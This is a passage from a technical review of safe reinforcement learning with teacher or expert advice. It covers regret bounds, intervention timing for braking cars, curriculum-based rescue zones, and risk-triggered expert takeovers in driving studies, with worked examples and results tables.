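For the last reduction, the researchers divide regret into two parts. One part comes from the learner taking worse actions than the teacher would in the same states. The other, which accounts for nearly all of the limit, comes from the learner reaching worse states than the teacher would have. To control this second part, they need local generalisation for where actions lead, meaning that advice from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same next states, with nearly the same probabilities, as the teacher's advice for the current state.

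If n is the number of dimensions of the state space, so that n numbers describe a state, the final theorem is

regret ≤ constant × L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d × log T + 1/σ)

where d is the VC dimension of the class of policies. With a finite Littlestone dimension instead, that number takes the place of d and the 1/σ disappears. The number of questions has a limit with the same power of T, multiplied by factors that include the size of the region the learner visits, raised to the power n.

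The exponent is always less than 1, so both quantities grow more slowly than T. But it gets close to 1 very quickly. The table leaves out everything except the power of T, so each entry applies to both regret and questions:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1,000 (10%) | 31,600 (3%) |
| 2 | 5/6 | 2,150 (22%) | 100,000 (10%) |
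| 10 | 21/22 | 6,600 (66%) | 534,000 (53%) |

With ten dimensions, the figure would fall to 10% of the steps only after 10²² steps, or about 30 trillion years at ten steps per second. For a camera image made of 12,288 numbers, the figure after 10,000 steps is 9,996, which is almost the same as asking at every step.

Plaut and colleagues call their limits "only barely sublinear" when n is large. This is because covering a space with many dimensions takes many questions, not because of the danger. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 limit on regret has exactly the same exponent, although it applies to problems in which the learner can recover from every error. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would improve their limits considerably, because the learner wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

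### Testing the assumptions

The learner doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure the exact distance to the nearest relevant answer, and that distance must reflect the danger. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. If the detector mistakes an edge square for a familiar one even once, the proof does not limit the damage.

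They defend the assumption with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good numerical description of the spots would place the two far apart. But whoever designs the description then has to know roughly where the danger begins, which is part of what the learner was supposed to find out from its teacher.

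At a drop, the risk jumps. If the teacher recommends pushing forward when the agent is ten centimetres from the edge, reusing that advice at the edge is fatal. The chance of survival falls from 1 to 0 over 0.1 metres, so L is at least 10 per metre. On the track in the example, now one metre long, the limit on added risk rises from 0.1 to 1, so it no longer rules anything out. Bringing the limit back to 0.1 takes a run of 100 million steps, with about a million questions.

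The teacher must also answer every question, however many there are, before the learner acts, and the environment has to pause until it does. The theorem does not account for delays like those Zhu, Meger and Dudek found in human experts.

The teacher must also always give the same answer in the same state, which people may not do. In the Q-OIL recordings, whether people took over depended partly on how the robot had progressed over the last several steps. Their answers to direct questions might be more consistent. If not, a designer could include the last nine positions in the state as well as the current one. For a robot on a track, that raises n from 1 to 10 and the limit for 10,000 steps from 1,000 to 6,600.

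The proof still assumes that the teacher's policy belongs to a learnable class that the learner knows in advance. This is reasonable for a program with a few adjustable settings, such as a simple controller, but nobody knows which class would contain a person's policy. If the class is too small to include that policy, the proof doesn't apply, and a very flexible class makes both d and the limit large.

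Computation also grows quickly. The concrete version of the learner approximates the policy class with a finite set of policies and keeps a weight for each. For a VC dimension of 3 and a run of 10,000 steps, the standard upper bound on the size of that set is about 7 × 10¹⁶. Faster methods exist for some cases, but Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### What a poor teacher costs

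The theorems differ greatly in what they require of a teacher, and in what happens when the teacher is safe but not very good.

| Result | What the teacher must do | What a mediocre teacher costs |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the optimal action | More questions and slower learning, but performance still approaches the best possible |
| Cohen and Hutter, performance | Follow any policy on the learner's list | The guaranteed level is the teacher's, though the learner may exceed it |
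| Cohen and Hutter, safety | Avoid the catastrophe in question | Nothing, if the teacher is safe |
| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | Carry out the learner's policy and report the result | Nothing, since the learner chooses the policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Nothing, if the teacher is safe |
| Plaut and colleagues, high reward | The same | The guaranteed level is the teacher's |

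Neither of the last two results requires a safe teacher. If the teacher has a 90% chance of surviving the run, the learner's chance is nearly 90% and its regret is close to zero. TS2C's limit on crashes depends on the teacher's safety in the same way. If the teacher is bound to cause a catastrophe sooner or later, low regret over a long run is trivial, because the teacher's own chance of surviving is close to zero. The limit for a shorter run still shows how quickly the learner becomes unsafe. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a teacher who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such teacher exists.

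Regret against a teacher also leaves out any reward the teacher itself fails to earn. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 per step and a cautious controller earns 0.6. A learner that matches the controller perfectly over 10,000 steps has no regret, but it earns 3,000 less reward than the best policy would. The learner in the 2025 paper cannot detect this loss, because its algorithm doesn't use rewards and learns only which actions the teacher takes. If its teacher were the controller that keeps well away from the drop, it would keep taking the long way round to the charging station.

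## When advice makes learning safer, and when it does not

Plaut and colleagues prove separate limits on catastrophes and on lost reward. Experimenters often don't separate the two. When they call a method safe and efficient, their evidence may be how fast the learner learns, how safe it is during training, or how much damage it does when it acts alone after training.

The driving study by Li and colleagues reported all three for several methods in MetaDrive.

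| Method | Dangerous events per 50,000 training steps | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best learner without a teacher | About 370 | 0.47 | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 56 | 2.1 | 30% |
| IWR | 49 | 4.0 | 70% |
| H-DSAC, the study's own method | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Copying recorded human driving | – | 0.12 | 0% |

IWR (intervention weighted regression) copies the person and gives extra weight to takeovers. During training, it had about an eighth as many dangerous events as the learner without a teacher, but when it drove alone, it crashed more than eight times as often. The completion rate doesn't show this, because a car that crashes four times and still reaches its destination counts as a success. The learner that only copied recordings had the fewest crashes, but it never completed a drive, and ending early left it little time to crash.

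Training for fewer steps doesn't ensure safe driving either. H-DSAC trained for a twentieth as many steps as the learner without a teacher, which by itself reduces the total damage, but HG-DAgger and IWR trained for equally few steps and still drove dangerously afterwards. Li and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for those two methods, so the methods' exact figures may partly reflect luck.

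### Help that comes too late

García and Fernández's main criticism of teacher advice is that it detects risk too late. Most of the methods they reviewed judge risk from the current state, and by the time a state looks risky, it may be impossible to avoid harm.

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, with no room to steer around it. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is

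speed² / (2 × braking) = 400 / 10 = 40 metres

If the teacher needs one second to react, the car travels another 20 metres before braking, so the learner has to call for help at least 60 metres from the lorry. A call at 30 metres is too late to prevent the crash. The car hits the lorry at 10 metres per second if the teacher brakes instantly, and at about 17 metres per second if the teacher takes a second to react.

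The learner's test for unfamiliar states may have worked as its designer intended. If the learner has only driven on open road, the first state that looks unfamiliar could be one in which a lorry fills the camera's view. The teacher then correctly advises braking, but too late to affect whether the car crashes.

A fixed warning distance doesn't solve the problem, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 metres per second, the same car needs 10 metres to brake, or 20 including the reaction time. A warning at 30 metres is early enough at this speed but too late at the higher one, where it has to come three seconds before the impact. A learner that makes ten decisions a second would have to detect trouble 30 decisions ahead.

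Takeovers have the same weakness when the switch is based on one action at a time. Blocking a bad action helps only if a safe one is still available. The Atari catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues blocked could all be avoided at the last moment, but a crash involving a heavy vehicle at speed cannot. Human teachers add further delays, as the experiments on late takeovers showed. PR-SRL's gradual handover calls the controller while the learner is still closer to its past experience, but that may have no relation to the distance from the lorry.

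### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

An unfamiliar state can be harmless. For example, a car that has only driven in daylight may enter an empty, floodlit car park at night. Its camera images are unlike any it has stored, so it keeps asking for help even though there is nothing to hit.

The more serious mismatch is a state that is both familiar and dangerous. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intersection where something blocks the view of other traffic. Suppose a hidden car pulls out on one crossing in 200. After 1,000 crossings, the learner has met about five such cars, and every measure of unfamiliarity is close to zero. The risk on the next crossing is still one in 200, because practice doesn't let the learner see whether a car is hidden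 there.

The robot's edge squares and the area around the obstacle in PI-SRL's parking task also stay dangerous, however familiar they become.

### Adding an estimate of long-term risk

García and Fernández therefore proposed that the learner should ask for advice both in states it hardly knows and in states where a learned estimate of long-term risk is above a threshold. The risk estimate could be Geibel and Wysotzki's estimated probability of reaching an error state, or Gehring and Precup's measure of how far the results of an action vary from what the learner predicted.

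The two tests complement each other. The unfamiliarity test needs no failures but may react late, while the risk estimate can provide a warning well in advance once the learner has seen enough failures. If the car has approached the lorry ten times from 80 metres and hit it three times, the estimated risk at 80 metres is 30%. With a threshold of 10%, the learner calls for help there, 20 metres before the last point where help would be useful.

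The teacher's help can also make the estimate too low. Once the learner starts asking at 80 metres, the teacher prevents the crashes. After 20 rescued approaches, the recorded crash rate is three in 30, or 10%, which is no longer above the threshold. The learner then stops asking, although it may have learned nothing about braking. To avoid this, the estimate should use only the approaches the learner drove itself.

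In 2015, García and Fernández described combining short-term and long-term detection as an open problem. Thrifty-DAgger, which Cai and colleagues later compared with their own method, combines novelty and risk for a learner that imitates an expert.

### Rescue zones chosen in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) addressed the timing problem without requiring the learner to recognize danger. The designer supplies a set of *interventions*, each consisting of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one. The teacher chooses which intervention applies at each stage of training. Turchetta and colleagues compare this to a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The parent, who doesn't need to be able to ride, first fits training wheels, later runs alongside, and finally leaves the child with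 only knee and elbow guards.

They distinguish two kinds of safety and give a condition for each. *Safety while learning* requires the trigger states to form a complete barrier, so that the learner can't reach an error state without first entering a trigger state and being moved to safety. On the robot's floor, one move from any edge square can take the robot over the drop, so the barrier has to include all ten. But the robot starts on one of these squares and can enter the charging station only from another, so a complete barrier would make the task impossible.

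*Eventual safety* concerns the finished policy when the teacher has gone. It requires

allowed rescues + allowed failures with the teacher ≤ allowed failures alone

where each term is an average per episode. If the learner may fail in 10% of episodes when it is alone, a policy that needs 0.08 rescues and has 0.02 failures per episode under supervision is good enough. At worst, every rescue would have been a failure.

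Safety during training doesn't guarantee that a learner will be safe without the teacher, and the reverse is also true. A child who always rides with training wheels never falls, but may always need them. If a teacher never intervenes, the learner has no protection during training, but if it eventually learns to stay within the failure limit, it will also do so alone.

Both guarantees depend on the rescues being safe. Turchetta and colleagues think this is realistic for systems such as aircraft stall prevention. They assumed it in their theory, then tested one environment where the assumption held and one where it did not.

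The first was Frozen Lake, a ten-by-ten grid with dangerous squares and a slippery surface that sends a fifth of all moves sideways. A soft reset returned the learner to where it had been one step earlier, and a hard reset returned it to the start.

| Intervention | Failures during training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,076 | 77% |
| Soft reset next to danger | 0 | 85% |
| Soft reset two squares from danger | 0 | 83% |
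| Hard reset next to danger | 0 | 0% |
| Soft resets, then hard resets | 0 | 96% |

With hard resets alone, training was perfectly safe, but the learner never found the goal. With soft resets, it found the goal, but mistakes had milder consequences than they would later, which is a version of the free-rescue problem. Learners trained first with soft resets and then with hard ones were safe during training and performed better afterwards than learners without a teacher.

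In the second environment, Lunar Lander, the learner must land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. The teacher stops the craft and moves it to a safer position if it leaves a funnel-shaped region above the pad, or if it is tilted too far or moving too fast vertically over the pad. These rescues sometimes fail. Each learner trained for 1.5 million steps.

| Intervention | Failures during training | Failures alone | Success alone |
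|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Narrow funnel, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |

Training with the narrow funnel was the safest, but it produced the most dangerous learner because the learner never practiced in large parts of the state space. Switching to the wide funnel reduced later failures to about a third.

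Failures fell from 1,228.8 for a learner with no protection to 1.6 with Turchetta and colleagues' method, a factor of about 770 that they describe as three orders of magnitude. This comparison doesn't show how the method would rank against other safety methods. In a repeat with three independently trained teachers, learners with the switch and learners without a teacher both succeeded about 89% of the time.

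The count of training failures also leaves out those that occurred while the teacher was finding the right sequence. To find it, the teacher tried 14 versions on classes of ten learners each. At one to three and a half failures per learner, those 140 learners would have crashed between 140 and almost 500 times. The teacher then judged each version by letting the trained learners fly unsupervised, which caused further crashes that the table does not include. For physical machines, the search would have to happen in a simulator. There is some evidence that the result would carry over, since the same sequence kept training failures below three on average for learners with noisy position sensors and for learners with a smaller network.

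### Calling an expert when a forecast looks bad

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built something close to the remedy that García and Fernández had proposed. Their method, SAGE, improves a driving policy that is already competent. A group of networks predicts the next few states and the chance of a violation such as a collision. An expert takes over if a risk score is above a threshold:

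risk score = β × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

threshold = highest setting − surprise × (highest setting − lowest setting)

Surprise, scaled here from 0 to 1, measures how wrong the networks' recent predictions were, and the system uses it as a proxy for unfamiliarity. Surprise only makes the system less tolerant of risk and can't trigger a takeover by itself.

For example, let β be 0.7 and let the threshold range from 0.2 to 0.5. With a 40% predicted chance of a collision and an uncertainty of 0.3, the risk score is 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.37. On a familiar road with a surprise of 0.1, the threshold is 0.47 and the learner keeps driving. On a strange road with a surprise of 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.26 and the expert takes over. In the empty car park, with no predicted collisions and an uncertainty of 0.6, the score is 0.18. This is below the minimum threshold of 0.2,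 so the learner keeps control however strange the place looks.

The forecast also addresses late detection if it extends far enough ahead. For the car approaching the lorry, it would have to cover at least three seconds. Hu and colleagues also make the penalty for a crash large enough to outweigh any reward collected before it. If a crash is certain in 30 steps, the reward is at most 1 per step and the discount is 0.99, the learner can collect a discounted total of about 26 points before the crash. The penalty is discounted to 74% of its value, so it has to be more than 35 to outweigh those points.

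Hu and colleagues intend the uncertainty term to reflect missing experience, but their formula averages the noise estimated by each network for its own prediction and does not measure how much the networks disagree. Uncertainty would therefore be low even when the networks make very different predictions, as long as each network's estimated noise is small.

Their main collision figures come from real traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers changed the behaviour of the surrounding cars to create harder versions, with sudden cut-ins, for example. In 100 scenes held back for testing, the collision rates were:

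| Learner | Original scenes | Harder scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL, which predicts risk but has no expert | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

These rates were measured after training. Hu and colleagues also tested the finished policies on the 400 training scenes, but those results don't show how often the cars crashed while learning. They say they removed the expert when evaluating a separate route-following task and replaying individual Waymo cases, but don't explicitly say so for the collision rates in the table. They also didn't test SAGE without its risk score or without the adjustable threshold, so we can't tell from the results which part helped.

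In the route-following task, each learner drove one route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to another. After the switch, collisions rose less for SAGE than for the learners without an expert, and takeovers became frequent at first and then rarer. This is the study's most direct evidence of safer learning. But the expert on the second route was a policy that had already trained there by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the Waymo expert had learned in the same way. The comparison leaves out any crashes during the experts' own earlier training. That hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real road those crashes would also cause damage.

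Hu and colleagues also tested a small ground robot in four indoor obstacle courses, where it reached the goal in all 80 trials. In one course, the expert usually stopped abruptly when another vehicle cut across its path, while the learner eventually learned to pass behind that vehicle. These results do not rule out occasional failures. If all four courses were equally difficult, a robot that failed 3.7% of the time would have a 5% chance of completing 80 trials in a row. The researchers warn that a poorly calibrated risk score can lead to late interventions and that the method does not guarantee safety.

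### Calling an expert when outcomes vary

Abouelazm and colleagues designed a learner that can ask for advice at an intersection that is familiar but still dangerous. The learner chooses a car's acceleration at intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, and predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single value. It asks for advice when several copies of its predictor disagree, which indicates missing experience, or when the worst returns it predicts for its chosen action are widely spread. That spread can remain large however often the learner has crossed the intersection.

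The spread of predicted returns is an imperfect sign of danger. García and Fernández had already pointed out that the returns of a policy heading for an error state can vary no more than those of a policy heading for the goal. Suppose that in this method a crash returns −100, a safe crossing returns 10, and the learner measures the variance of the worst quarter of its predicted returns. If the chance of a crash is 5%, crashes make up a fifth of that quarter and the variance is 1,936. If the chance is 30%, the whole quarter is crashes and the variance is zero. The learner would then ask for advice when the danger was moderate but not when it was severe, unless its other signal was high.

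The threshold for asking is also relative, because the learner compares its current uncertainty with a chosen percentile of recent values. At the 90th percentile, for example, it asks in roughly the most uncertain tenth of its recent states by each measure, whether that period was safe or full of near misses.

When the learner asks for advice, it follows the expert for several steps and then may not ask again for a while. The expert is a rule-based program with access to the position of every vehicle. The researchers tested the learner without the expert, at intersections that were not used in training. The failure rates below combine collisions, leaving the road and running out of time.

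| Advice during training | Maximum share of steps with advice | Failures at three-quarters of maximum traffic | Failures at maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| One step at a time | 50% | 32.7% | 47.2% |
| Five steps, then a five-step pause | 25% | 30.6% | 42.3% |
| Five steps, then a five-step pause | 50% | 26.4% | 39.2% |
| Five steps, then a five-step pause | 75% | 35.8% | 52.9% |

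Advice on single steps barely helped, probably because one step of braking does not show the learner a whole manoeuvre. Too much advice was worse than none, since the learner got too little practice on its own. The improvement at maximum traffic is uncertain, because results without advice varied by about 13 percentage points between runs.

Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that their method makes exploration safer, but they report results for the finished policy and don't count crashes during training. The five-step pause could even increase those crashes, because the learner can't ask for help during it, however dangerous the situation becomes. The pause is useful for learning, but a system meant to prevent damage would need an exception for emergencies.

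After training, the spread of predicted returns can partly replace the teacher. With the car set to brake to a stop whenever the spread was unusually wide, its success rate at three-quarters of maximum traffic rose from 73.5% to 76%.

### What the evidence supports, and what is missing

Advice reduced damage during training when the teacher could step in before failure became unavoidable and could reliably rescue the learner. In Frozen Lake, the teacher could do both, and training failures fell to zero. In Lunar Lander, the rescues were imperfect but still prevented nearly all the failures. Neither result required the teacher to be good at the task. To be safe alone as well, the learner had to practice in conditions that gradually became more like those without a teacher, which is why the changes from soft to hard resets and from the narrow to the wide funnel mattered.

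The evidence for asking based on predicted risk is less complete. Neither of the 2026 driving studies compares learners that ask in unfamiliar states, in risky states, in both, and at random, with the same expert and the same number of requests. Without equal numbers of requests, a learner could appear safer because the expert drove more of the time. The experiment would also have to count crashes during and after training to show whether the remedy from 2015 works.

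The effect of timing on damage also needs a direct test. Zhu, Meger and Dudek varied how late an expert stepped in, but they measured the finished policy, not the damage done during training. In a comparable experiment, researchers could call the same teacher one, two, three or four seconds before a predicted crash and count the crashes that still happened. Calling earlier should prevent more crashes, but it also produces more false alarms and gives the learner less practice in situations it will eventually face alone. None of these studies measures which timing best balances these effects.
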